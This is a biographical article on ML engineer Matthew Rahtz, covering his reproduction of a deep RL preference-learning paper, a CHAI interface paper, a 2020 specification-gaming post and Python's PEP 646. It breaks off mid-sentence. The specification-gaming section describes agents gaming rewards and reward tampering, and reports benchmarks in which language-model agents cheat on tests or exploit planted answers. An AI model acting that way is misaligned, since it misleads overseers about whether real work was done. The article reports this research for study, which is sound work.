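# Matthew Rahtz: research engineering and AI safety work

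## Early path and the reproduction of a deep reinforcement learning paper, to 2018

Matthew Rahtz is a machine learning engineer and researcher who went on to work on AI safety at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their best-known piece of writing is *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), a long blog post about rebuilding a published experiment from its written description. They also co-authored papers on how people can tell an artificial agent what they want and on how an agent can learn about danger without first encountering it.

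Little is public about Rahtz's earlier background. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (2019), a paper by Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, came out of an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. On its first page, Rahtz gave their address as the Institute of Neuroinformatics of the University of Zürich and ETH Zürich, and named no degree. The only background Rahtz gave in the 2018 post is that they had access to a university's computing cluster and did the project in their spare time.

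The only trace of other work is an undated notebook on Rahtz's website, *Anomaly Detection with K-Means Clustering*, from a machine-learning workshop for the "Systems group at Sanger", presumably the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre. Rahtz's half of the workshop taught system administrators to spot odd patterns in a signal such as a server's load. The program cuts the signal into short pieces, groups them into typical shapes, tries to rebuild new data from those shapes, and treats a bad fit as a warning. Rahtz later added a note at the top saying that readers had pointed out that clustering pieces of a time series in this way may be meaningless, and that people should be wary of using it in practice. Rahtz mentions no job title, and their GitHub profile has no biography, just two pinned projects, the 2018 reproduction and a guitar synthesiser in JavaScript.

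In the post and the documentation of its code, Rahtz gives no reason for turning to AI safety. They write that the original experiment was one of the coolest things of the previous year, and that people had recommended reproducing papers as a way to get better at machine learning. The paper they picked had a safety motive, since its authors worried about trained systems whose objectives differ from human values, but this is at most a hint about Rahtz's own reasons.

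### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can in some environment, such as a video game. The agent receives observations and chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which training adjusts to increase the total reward. In deep RL, the policy is a neural network. The reward comes from a reward function, a formula or program that scores the agent's behaviour. For the table-tennis game Pong, this function is easy to write because it only has to give plus one when the opponent misses the ball and minus one when the agent does. Many parts of a training run are random, including the network's starting weights and the agent's exploratory moves. A number called the random seed fixes them, and runs that differ only in seed can end very differently.

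For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The function would have to compute reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted. The paper's method, preference learning, replaces the function with a reward model, a neural network that learns from human feedback to predict reward.

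Three processes run at the same time. The agent plays, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that a reward model predicts. The system picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's play and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or says the two can't be compared. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

The ingenious part is getting from a choice between two clips to a score for every moment. The model assigns a reward to each moment and adds these up over each clip, which gives the sums R1 and R2. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is then

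P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

If R1 = 2 and R2 = 1, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The penalty on the model is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person picks clip 1, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if they pick clip 2. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these penalties over all the answers so far. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the difference between two players' Elo points gives the odds that one beats the other.

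Only the difference between the sums matters, so R1 = 102 and R2 = 101 also give 0.73, and the answers don't determine the overall level of the rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalise the model's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the agent trains on it. Rahtz later got stuck close to this step.

The method worked with feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent trained on human answers did better than one trained by a standard algorithm on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Christiano and colleagues also found that people had to keep giving answers throughout training. When all the answers were collected at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. Anyone rebuilding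 the system therefore has to get the labelling, the reward model and the agent running together.

### What Rahtz built, and what broke

Rahtz lists three milestones in the documentation for the code, *learning-from-human-preferences*. In the first, an agent learned to move a dot to the middle of a square in an environment Rahtz made. In the second, an agent learned to play Pong. Both used synthetic preferences, which are choices made by a program with access to the true score instead of by a person. In the third, an agent learned from real human choices to drive alongside the other cars in Enduro. That run took about two and a half hours, and the first hour was spent collecting 500 choices.

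Rahtz's reproduction was partial, covering two of the original seven Atari games and none of the eight simulated robotics tasks. Rahtz also left out several parts of the method. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. Rahtz's early tests suggested that picking clips at random succeeded more often, which Christiano and colleagues had also seen on some tasks. The result is decent evidence that the core idea works in a simpler form, but it does not check the published learning curves.

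Rahtz omitted one adjustment because of a misunderstanding. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random ten per cent of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. Rahtz wrote that they could not see a way to implement this that would affect training, used the unadjusted formula, and later added a pointer to a further entry in the code repository. The adjustment does affect training, because without it the penalty for a single surprising answer can grow without limit, while with it the penalty cannot exceed −ln 0.05, about 3.0. A labeller's accidental wrong answer therefore distorts the model much less.

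Rahtz lost about two months to the worst bug. The system feeds each frame of the game to both the policy and the reward model, and Rahtz had forgotten to normalise the pixels for the reward model. The code also normalised the predicted rewards incorrectly. Training runs kept failing even though the reward model's accuracy, the share of choices it predicted correctly, looked fine. The formula above partly explains this. Accuracy depends only on which of R1 and R2 is larger, so it doesn't change when the rewards are wrongly scaled, even though the policy is trained on those rewards.

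Rahtz found the bug by investigating an unexpectedly large improvement. Feeding in the difference between successive frames improved training far more than seemed warranted in such a simple environment. Rahtz realised that subtracting one frame from the next sets an unchanging background to zero, which suggested a problem with normalisation.

A second bug, involving dropout, turned up during the final clean-up. Dropout switches off a random part of a network at each training step. The reward model processes the two clips of a pair with two copies of one network, and dropout should switch off the same units in both copies, but in Rahtz's implementation it switched off different ones. Correcting the mistake broke training completely, although the prediction accuracy again looked exactly the same. Rahtz does not explain why the incorrect version worked.

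When everything seemed to be working, Rahtz started writing tests and could not get the moving dot, the easiest task, to train. They went back to the job that had originally succeeded and ran three more copies with different random seeds. The same settings worked in only one of the three runs.

### Costs and seeds

Rahtz expected the reproduction to take three months, an estimate they meant to be pessimistic, but it took about eight. Some of the delay came from fitting a side project around the rest of their life. They spent most of their working hours debugging. Getting the system to work on a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the code. The project cost about $850, which horrified them.

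| Where the runs took place | Computing time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Google Compute Engine | 150 GPU hours; 7,700 CPU core-hours | $650 |
| FloydHub, a cloud service for machine learning | 292 GPU hours | $200 |
| University cluster | 1,500 hours on 4 to 16 CPU cores | none |

Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of one Atari run at about $25. That figure covers a run whose settings already work. Rahtz spent $850, enough for 34 such runs, and most of it went on finding working settings.

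They also worked out the cost of testing a single idea on Pong. One run took ten hours with 16 parallel workers, or 160 hours of CPU time, so three seeds took 480 hours, or 20 days, of CPU time. At $0.50 an hour for an eight-core machine, each run cost $5 and all three cost $15. This estimate may be low because it assumes 16 workers running on eight cores. A laboratory could easily afford this, but the cost adds up for a student with dozens of ideas to test.

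*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) suggests that three seeds may be too few. Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the averages was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), even though every run used the same algorithm and settings. A researcher who had labelled one group "old algorithm" and the other "new algorithm" could have reported an improvement that did not exist. Henderson and colleagues declined to recommend a fixed number of runs.

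By that standard three seeds are too few to compare two algorithms, as Rahtz knew; they quote a warning that even five may not be enough. But they were mostly testing whether a given setup worked at all, which is easier. If a setup succeeds in a third of runs, a single run has a one-in-three chance of making it look reliable. Three runs would all succeed only about 4% of the time, so three successes are some evidence that the setup is reliable. Three failures are weaker evidence that it doesn't work, since all three runs would fail about 30% of the time. The original paper's standard was no stricter. Its Atari curves average three runs each, except those with real human feedback, which come from a single run.

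Henderson and colleagues also support Rahtz's advice never to write your own RL algorithm when it is only one part of a larger system. They compared three published implementations of one algorithm on the running robot, with the same network size, and the final scores averaged 1,939, 834 and 205. Someone who writes a fourth version and gets a poor score cannot tell whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the system around it.

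### Working when each run takes ten hours

Most programmers debug by trying things. If a test takes ten seconds, checking the first idea that comes to mind is faster than thinking about it, and each check gives new evidence. Rahtz kept this habit at first, even though his runs lasted overnight, and he describes how a week can go by at one guess a day with nothing solved.

Rahtz's solution was to run fewer experiments and think more before each one. They would spend up to an hour listing every possible cause and weighing each against all the evidence so far, then choose the run that would best distinguish between them. At one stage they went several days without starting a run, which would be hard to do for someone with only an hour a day to work.

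Thinking over such long stretches needs a memory, so they kept a log in four parts:

1. the specific output they were working on at that moment;
2. thoughts in progress, such as hypotheses and possible next steps;
3. the runs under way, each with the question it should answer;
4. the results, sorted by type of run.

By the end, Rahtz was writing down nearly everything they thought. This took considerable extra work, but they found it worthwhile, partly because they noticed some bugs only when they compared a result with a note from weeks before.

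Before launching a run, Rahtz would also ask, "How surprised would I be if this run failed?" If the answer was "not very", they imagined finding the next morning that it had failed, asked what had probably gone wrong, fixed that, and repeated the exercise until a failure would have been a real surprise.

Rahtz's advice to follow up confusion best fits the bugs. Rahtz distinguishes the feeling of having seen something unexpected from other kinds of unease, such as knowing that a piece of code is ugly, which can wait. They followed this rule with the frame differences. They admit that they didn't follow it when the system slowed down slightly as it ran. They took this for an inefficiency, and so missed a multithreading bug for several months.

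All this is one person's account of one project, and nobody has tested whether keeping the log or imagining failures saves time. Rahtz warns that their advice to record every possible measurement may partly reflect hindsight, since they now know which measurements would have helped.

### Engineering skill and research skill

Rahtz thought the project had improved their engineering a lot. They could recognise common RL mistakes, and their workflow was much better. But their research ability, which they had set out to improve, had not grown much. They came to see the hard part of research as finding ideas that are interesting but also concrete and tractable. That requires a large stock of concepts and good taste about what will be useful to others, and they had gained little of either from eight months of debugging.

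They suggest other projects for people with that aim, such as reading influential papers and writing summaries and critical analyses of them. Somebody who wants both skills might look for an interesting paper with clean code and try to extend it. Rahtz did not try these alternatives for comparison, so the suggestions are informed guesses.

The code had at least one group of later users, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which took it over. In spring 2020 Cody Wild did most of the work of turning it from a script with three fixed environments into a component that researchers can wrap around other environments with pixel observations. According to CHAI's README, Rahtz had written most of nearly every file. Other uptake looks modest, as the software index Ecosyste.ms counted 31 stars and 7 forks for CHAI's version in May 2025. The method itself spread much further, and Lambert, in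 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data the engine of this kind of fine-tuning for language models.

Parts of the post are out of date. The TensorFlow tips concern the library's first version, which needs Python 3.7 or older, and the prices and the praise for FloydHub date from 2018. More important, run times for simple games have fallen sharply. Documentation for CleanRL, a library of RL algorithms, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, lists five to ten minutes for learning Pong from its ordinary score. At that speed, three seeds fit into half an hour, and trying things may again work better than thinking about them. Rahtz's rule applied only to slow runs, so it still holds for large models, where a run can take far longer than a night.

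The distinction between engineering and research has come up again in tests of AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each, and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question on this had expected them to get stuck in errors. Both of the agents' papers got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore the question but settled on an approach after five. When reviews were negative, the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction.

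Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had done the work. Still, the agents were competent at building and running experiments but lacked the judgement to tell which ones were worth running, which roughly fits the pattern Rahtz described. The fit is imperfect because the agents also did badly at much of what Rahtz counts as engineering, such as weighing rival explanations and refusing to settle for the first. Rahtz grants that engineering skill and research judgement overlap.

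The engineering side is not solved for every agent either. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had four agents, three of them running on open-weight models, try to reproduce one central result from each of 100 recent papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers with released code, data and trained weights. The best rate was 15% where there was no code and the agent had to write the method from the description. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Rahtz's two months on normalisation suggest that such checks also have limits, because the reward model's accuracy, which Rahtz had been watching, was fine throughout.

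## Specifying tasks for agents: the Berkeley internship and specification gaming, 2018 to 2020

Rahtz interned at CHAI in 2018, the year the blog post about the reproduction appeared. CHAI's staff page, *Our People*, doesn't give the months, but it lists two degrees that the interface paper doesn't mention: a master's in Neural Systems and Computation from ETH Zürich and a bachelor's in electronic engineering from the University of York. According to CHAI's *Congratulations to Our 2017/2018 Intern Cohort!* (2019), interns stayed for a semester, and each pursued their own research project with a PhD student as mentor.

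Rahtz wrote in that notice that they were leaving with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable". They did not describe the old view or the new one, and because the notice was congratulatory, it may have left out any complaints. Still, the remark concerns judging which ideas are worth pursuing, a skill that Rahtz thought eight months of debugging had done little to improve.

### Building a task out of simpler behaviours

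Rahtz wrote the interface paper with James Fang, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, all at Berkeley, for a 2019 workshop on learning with humans in the loop. It starts from a weakness of preference learning, the method Rahtz had reproduced. A person who compares clips can only judge what the agent happens to do. If a simulated spacecraft never comes close to landing, no comparison can teach it that landing is good. Rahtz and colleagues therefore let the person steer the agent into situations worth judging:

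1. The user watches recordings of the agent acting at random and looks for a useful situation, such as the spacecraft flying level and slowly. They label video frames as examples or counterexamples of it, about 400 for each situation.
2. A neural network learns from the labels to estimate the probability that the agent is in that situation. This network is a classifier.
3. An RL algorithm trains a policy, using the classifier's probability as the reward. The agent collects the most reward by getting into the situation and staying there.
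4. The user demonstrates a harder task by chaining these simple policies. At each step, the program shows a short video of what each policy would do next. The user picks the best one, and the next choice starts from where that video ended.
5. A new policy learns from the demonstrations and can become a building block in the next round.

In the last step, choosing one of four policies also ranks it above the other three, and a reward model can learn from those rankings. Rahtz and colleagues had first tried training a policy to copy the demonstrations, but the copies often performed much worse than the originals. To their surprise, combining copying with preference learning also did worse than preference learning alone.

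They tested the interface on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The craft is hard to fly by hand because it has to tilt to move sideways, and players can easily tilt it too far. The four building blocks were policies for steadying the descent, flying steadily left, flying steadily right, and dropping with the engines off. The steadying policy sometimes drifted sideways by mistake, so the user labelled frames of the drift and trained the left and right policies to do it on purpose.

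Defining the four policies took about an hour. With them, the user landed the craft in the right zone in 80% of demonstrations. Eight demonstrations took about 15 minutes of human time. After 90 minutes of training, the resulting policy landed successfully in over 90% of episodes in all three runs, each with a different seed.

Ordinary preference learning, also with 15 minutes of human time, succeeded in only one of three runs. In the other two, the craft learned to hover and never produced clips that a person could have used to teach it to land. An imitation method called DAgger learned to land, but it often crashed or missed the target.

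This is thin evidence that the interface is better. Two of the six preference-based runs failed, both with the older method. If the two methods were equally reliable, two failures would both fall on the older one one time in five. The comparison also leaves out the hour spent on the building blocks, which the other methods did not get. Rahtz and colleagues wanted a non-technical user to be able to build a policy from scratch, but they reported no trial with such users and tested only one game. The hovering is more persuasive than the count of runs, because it is the failure one would expect when a person cannot control what the agent tries.

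The interface still relies on the classifier being right, because a policy trained on the classifier's output learns to do whatever raises that output, whether or not the spacecraft is doing what the user meant.

### The 2020 post on specification gaming

By April 2020 Rahtz was writing with DeepMind's safety researchers about this kind of mismatch. CHAI lists Rahtz as a research engineer at DeepMind but gives no starting date. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term for behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving its purpose. Researchers often call this reward hacking. A student who copies homework to get a good mark is an everyday example.

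Rahtz is fourth of the nine people who signed the post, after Victoria Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato and Vladimir Mikulik and before Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar, Zac Kenton, Jan Leike and Shane Legg. They did not say who contributed what, so no particular idea in it can be credited to Rahtz. The group had collected around 60 examples from existing lists and other researchers, and the post sorts some of them by cause.

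One cause of specification gaming is badly designed reward shaping. An agent that gets reward only at the end of a task may never reach the end by trial and error, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the agent was supposed to finish the race quickly but also earned points for hitting green blocks on the track. It learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

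Suppose, for illustration, that finishing is worth 10 points, and that a small loop passes three blocks worth 1 point each, which keep reappearing. If the boat has time for 20 laps of the loop, it earns 20 × 3 = 60 points by circling and 10 by heading for the finish. Circling is the best policy for this reward, so a better learning algorithm would not help.

Designers can avoid this by paying for changes in position instead of for events. They give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the boat is to the finish. When the boat moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the bonus

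F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor, γ, is the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the bonus is just the change in potential. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loop takes the boat through potentials of 2, 5 and 3 and back to 2. The bonuses are +3, −2 and −1, which sum to zero. Twenty laps therefore also earn zero, less than the 10 points for finishing.

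The same cancellation works for any route. When the discounted bonuses are added up, each potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total after T steps is γ^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(first state), which doesn't depend on the agent's actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the value of every policy shifts by the same amount, so the policies stay in the same order.

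*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can still earn a shaping bonus, contrary to a common simplification. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the potential is −10 everywhere except at the finish, where it is zero. Each move around the loop earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, so a boat that circles forever collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A boat that crosses the line on its first move gets a bonus of 10 immediately, so circling gives no advantage.

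Krakovna and colleagues mention potential-based rewards in a single sentence. The idea relies on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. Adding a bonus of this form preserves the best policy in every environment. For any other bonus, there is at least one environment where no policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has no general guarantee. An apple-collecting agent in Rahtz's 2022 work also gamed its bonus.

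### Other ways to miss the intention

Even without shaping, a designer can describe the final outcome incompletely. In one experiment, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A fuller description would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. In a later discussion, one of the post's writers explained that the reward was a fixed bonus for grasping the block with its bottom face above 3 cm, so lifting it higher did not increase the reward. This was also a shaping reward, so the causes of misspecification in the post overlap.

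Learning the reward from people avoids having to write such a list, but people can be fooled. Krakovna and colleagues cite an example from Christiano and colleagues' paper on preference learning, in which a simulated hand was learning to grasp an object. The hand hovered between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp to the human judge. A reward model can also generalise badly to behaviour it was not trained on. More feedback can correct such errors once the agent starts to exploit them.

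Agents also exploit bugs in simulators. One simulated robot learning to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption that the designer never thought to check, which can also happen in the real world. For example, the designer of a traffic management system might assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a clever enough agent might find one.

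The last cause is reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that delivers or stores its reward. A reward function exists as a file on a computer or as preferences in somebody's head, so an agent acting in the real world may be able to change it. The traffic system could earn a high score by giving people useful directions, or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. In the extreme case, a very advanced system could take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward to a high value.

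### Whose problem is it?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a loophole can be good news for somebody developing RL algorithms. Atari games test whether an algorithm can find ways to score, so finding an unexpected way is a sign of strength. The same ingenuity is a problem for somebody who wants the blocks stacked. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped block to Move 37, the surprising and pivotal move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They admit that they have no objective way to tell the good solutions from the bad.

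From this follows their main prediction, that correct specification can become more important as algorithms improve. A weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and end up near the intended behaviour by default, while a strong one finds it. They leave three challenges open:

- capturing the human idea of a task in a reward function;
- avoiding false assumptions about the environment, or designing agents that correct them instead of exploiting them;
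- preventing reward tampering.

Readers on an online forum for AI safety research liked the examples, but some said that most of the content was already obvious to them. The reply was that the post was an introduction for machine-learning researchers and did not aim to present new concepts. One reader asked why the other two challenges would matter if the first were solved. The answer is that even a perfect idea of the task has to be implemented on a real machine, where the programmer can make wrong assumptions and the agent can interfere. This is a good answer, but it means that the list describes where things go wrong more than it explains why.

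Another reader complained that the post gave RL researchers no action to take, since its diagram labels gaming as "valid" within algorithm design. Participants in the discussion settled on asking these researchers to talk to safety specialists before deploying an RL system in the real world.

### Do stronger agents game more?

The 2020 examples came mostly from games and simulated robots. Language-model agents allow a better test of the prediction because researchers can present the same loophole to many models of different strengths.

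*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of standard programming problems so that they contradicted the written task. It told models to follow the written task, so they could pass the tests only by cheating. On problems from real software projects, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 54% of problems with one kind of alteration and 76% with the other. But the newer, more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so cheating does not always rise with ability.

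*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives similar support with a different design. It planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file with the answer in it, in tasks that called for honest work, and counted how often agents used them. The overall rates for nine current agents ran from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. On matched tasks, earlier models cheated less even when they found the opportunity. This fits the prediction but not quite the reason Krakovna and colleagues gave for it, which was that strong algorithms would find loopholes that weak ones miss.

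*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. It gave coding agents visible tests for single features and withheld tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, and the stronger models did better on the hidden ones, though never perfectly. However, a weak model that works honestly but builds parts that don't fit together would also fail the hidden tests, so this measure doesn't separate gaming from lack of skill.

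*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) recreated the circling boat in a small text version where the agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow, and continued after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps without being told the goal. Çağatan and Zhao then used RL to train smaller models, which had shown no such gaming before, on the visible reward alone. After training, the two largest of these models earned about 22 points of visible reward and almost nothing on the hidden score for real progress.

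Training on a faulty reward clearly produced the gaming here, but the models found only simple exploits. They settled on the first behaviour that earned reward. Qwen's laps earned about 24 points, so the intended behaviour was rewarded at least as well.

The way people state a task can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents running the same model programming problems with one faulty test and an explicit rule against cheating to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who joined a team with an empty record and did not get that sentence. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments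 and used only programming problems, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

Better instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but they don't always. On simpler problems, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and report flawed tests. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a rule about valid solutions lowered cheating by only about six percentage points, from a rate above 50%.

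These results complicate the post's view that gaming comes from a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the algorithm. Vaid's agents had a correct written rule, and many broke it. Krakovna and colleagues could reply that they count the training environment as part of the specification, so the mistake may lie in what earlier training rewarded. That would fit the differences between models, since Claude Opus 5.5, given the same rule and shown the same kind of accepted cheat, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But it also means that a user can describe a task perfectly and still get an agent that games it.

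## Describing array shapes in Python's type system, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022 Rahtz also worked on the Python programming language. They wanted to let programmers state the layout of the arrays of numbers in their code, so that a tool could find mistakes before the code ran. This was general engineering work, and the reasons Rahtz and their co-authors gave for it were clearer documentation and easier debugging, not AI safety.

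### Swapped dimensions

An array is a block of numbers arranged along one or more dimensions, and its shape is the list of those dimensions' sizes. Machine learning libraries often call arrays tensors. A batch of colour videos needs five dimensions: video, frame, height, width and colour channel. Programmers who record the order of the dimensions usually do so in a comment, which Python ignores.

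Suppose a program stores predicted rewards for 32 clips of 25 moments each in a 32 × 25 array, and adds along the second dimension to get a total for each clip. If another part of the program builds the array as 25 × 32, the same instruction adds the rewards from all 32 clips at each moment instead. Python raises no error when this produces 25 meaningless totals, and if each clip had 32 moments, even the number of totals would look right.

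Mendoza, Rahtz and colleagues (2020) warn in *PEP 646* that bugs like this can take days to track down. Rahtz had spent far longer on the silent normalisation bug of 2018, but a shape check would have missed it because normalising an array doesn't change its shape.

A static type checker looks for mistakes in a program without running it. Python programmers can annotate a function with the types it accepts and returns, such as numbers or text. A checker such as Mypy compares each call with the annotation and reports any mismatch, such as text passed where the function needs a number. This is particularly helpful in machine learning, where a program may run for hours before it reaches the faulty line.

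Python has type variables for functions that work with many types. Each variable stands for one type, which the type checker works out from the call. For example, a function that returns the first item of a list can take a list of T and return a T, so the checker can infer that a list of strings gives a string. A library could use two type variables to define an array class with two labelled dimensions, such as Height and Width, but it would need separate classes for arrays with three and four dimensions, with much the same code in each.

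### One variable for any number of dimensions

Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP) 646, "Variadic Generics", solves this problem. Mark Mendoza, Rahtz, Pradeep Kumar Srinivasan and Vincent Siles wrote the proposal, which introduces the TypeVarTuple, a variable that stands for any number of types, including none. A single Array class can then describe arrays with any number of dimensions.

The proposal includes a function that removes the batch dimension and keeps the rest. Here it is with two calls:

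```python
Shape = TypeVarTuple('Shape')

def del_batch_axis(x: Array[Batch, *Shape]) -> Array[*Shape]: ...

images: Array[Batch, Height, Width]
image = del_batch_axis(images)   # accepted: Array[Height, Width]
del_batch_axis(image)            # rejected: starts with Height
```

In the first call, the checker matches Batch with Batch and assigns the remaining labels, Height and Width, to Shape. The function returns an array with the labels in Shape, so the result is Array[Height, Width]. The second call fails because the function requires an array whose first label is Batch. The same definition works for videos, where Shape would hold four labels.

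If a programmer labels an array Array[Batch, Time] when the data is really arranged by time first, the checker accepts the label without comparing it to the data.

Labels can name either the kind of dimension or its size. Rahtz was already hosting regular online calls about the subject. The invitation to one of them, *Tensor typing* (Rahtz, 2020), proposed to argue a second time that Batch should by default mean "a batch-like dimension" and not a specific number such as 32. A checker that compares kinds can catch swapped dimensions even when both have size 32, while one that compares sizes can catch a mismatch between a batch of 32 and a batch of 64. PEP 646 lets each library choose either meaning.

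TypeVarTuple also has uses outside machine learning. For example, some functions take another function and the arguments to call it with. TypeVarTuple lets a type checker verify that those arguments fit the function, and reject a call that passes text and a number in the wrong order.

### An experimental library

DeepMind released the library tensor_annotations shortly before the 2020 holidays. It mainly contains dimension labels and type stubs, which are files that list a library's functions and their types without the working code. The stubs describe how functions in Google's machine learning libraries TensorFlow and JAX change an array's shape. The announcement, *Release* (Rahtz), gives an example in which one function returns an array labelled Time, Batch and another expects Batch, Time. Mypy reports the mismatch on the line that passes the array to the second function.

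PyTorch, the rival library from Facebook, already had "named tensors", which carry labels while the program runs. In *Feedback on PEP 646 (relevant to tensor typing)*, a post to PyTorch's users, one of the people drafting the proposal explained why they wanted something else. TensorFlow had never fully adopted named tensors, and the drafters worried that the approach would require too much work from library authors in general. Stubs can describe a library without changing it. The drawback is that programmers still refer to dimensions by number when they call a function. For example, they specify dimension 3 to sum over, and the checker can only confirm afterwards that the Channels label is gone.

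The library first appeared without TypeVarTuple, so it had separate classes called Tensor1, Tensor2 and so on. The post's writer suspected this would put people off, and presented PEP 646 as the one feature needed to run the experiment properly. The writer was not sure the approach was right.

### From first draft to Python 3.11

The proposal dates from 16 September 2020. In October Mendoza, Rahtz and Siles (2020) circulated a first draft, *Variadic Generics*. They named the new variable ListVariadic and aimed for Python 3.10. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, became the proposal's sponsor. After rereading the proposal in March 2021, he praised Rahtz as its primary author and editor, and thanked Srinivasan and Eric Traut for implementing the design in two type checkers.

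Rahtz repeatedly argued for keeping the proposal small. In February 2021, Traut wanted an explicit way to write "an array of any shape", because a type checker otherwise can't tell a deliberate choice from a forgotten annotation. Rahtz accepted that this was a drawback but felt strongly that arrays of arbitrary shape should wait for a later proposal. They had some important uses at DeepMind in mind, which they did not describe, and thought shape checking would be useful there only if the design was exactly right. The final text nevertheless includes a notation for arrays of any shape, Array[*Tuple[Any, ...]], built on a form that Rahtz had found too wordy in February.

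On 20 March 2021 Rahtz posted the final call for comments, *PEP 646 (Variadic Generics)* (Rahtz, 2021). Stephan Hoyer, who worked on NumPy, Python's standard array library, replied that the request for shape checking had more votes than any other issue on NumPy's GitHub page. He thought the proposal was an excellent foundation but expected that people would need to experiment to find the best way to use it.

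On 17 November 2021, Warsaw (2021) announced in *SC Acceptance* that Python's Steering Council, which decides on changes to the language, had unanimously accepted the proposal. Its authors were still discussing final changes, and Matthew Rahtz (2021) replied that one had turned out to be trickier than expected.

In January 2022, Petr Viktorin, a new member of the Council, asked more questions. One was about a shorthand for a pair of arrays, each with its own TypeVarTuple. Viktorin asked which array would get the label if a programmer filled in only Height. Rahtz reasoned from Python's existing rules that the first array should take every label and the second none, a result Rahtz found odd but correct. Van Rossum objected that the case was ambiguous. Rahtz agreed the next day and suggested forbidding it.

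They did not adopt a related suggestion from Van Rossum, who wanted to allow several TypeVarTuples wherever the meaning was clear. Rahtz answered that there was no simple rule for when it was clear, and that listing the cases would lengthen an already long document and might lead the Council to review it again. On 19 January the Council accepted the revised proposal, with a note that left type checkers some freedom on this question.

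Rahtz also did much of the programming. Rahtz and Zijlstra (2022) added the feature to Python's typing module in March, in *Implement PEP 646 changes to typing.py*. Rahtz, Waygood and Zijlstra (2022) wrote the feature's official documentation in April. Python 3.11 came out on 24 October 2022, according to Python's release notes (2022).

### Would it do what people wanted?

While the proposal was before the Council, Cecil Curry argued that it probably wouldn't do what everyone wanted. Curry wrote beartype, a tool that checks types while a program runs. In *PEP 646* (Curry), a message of April 2021, he made three main objections:

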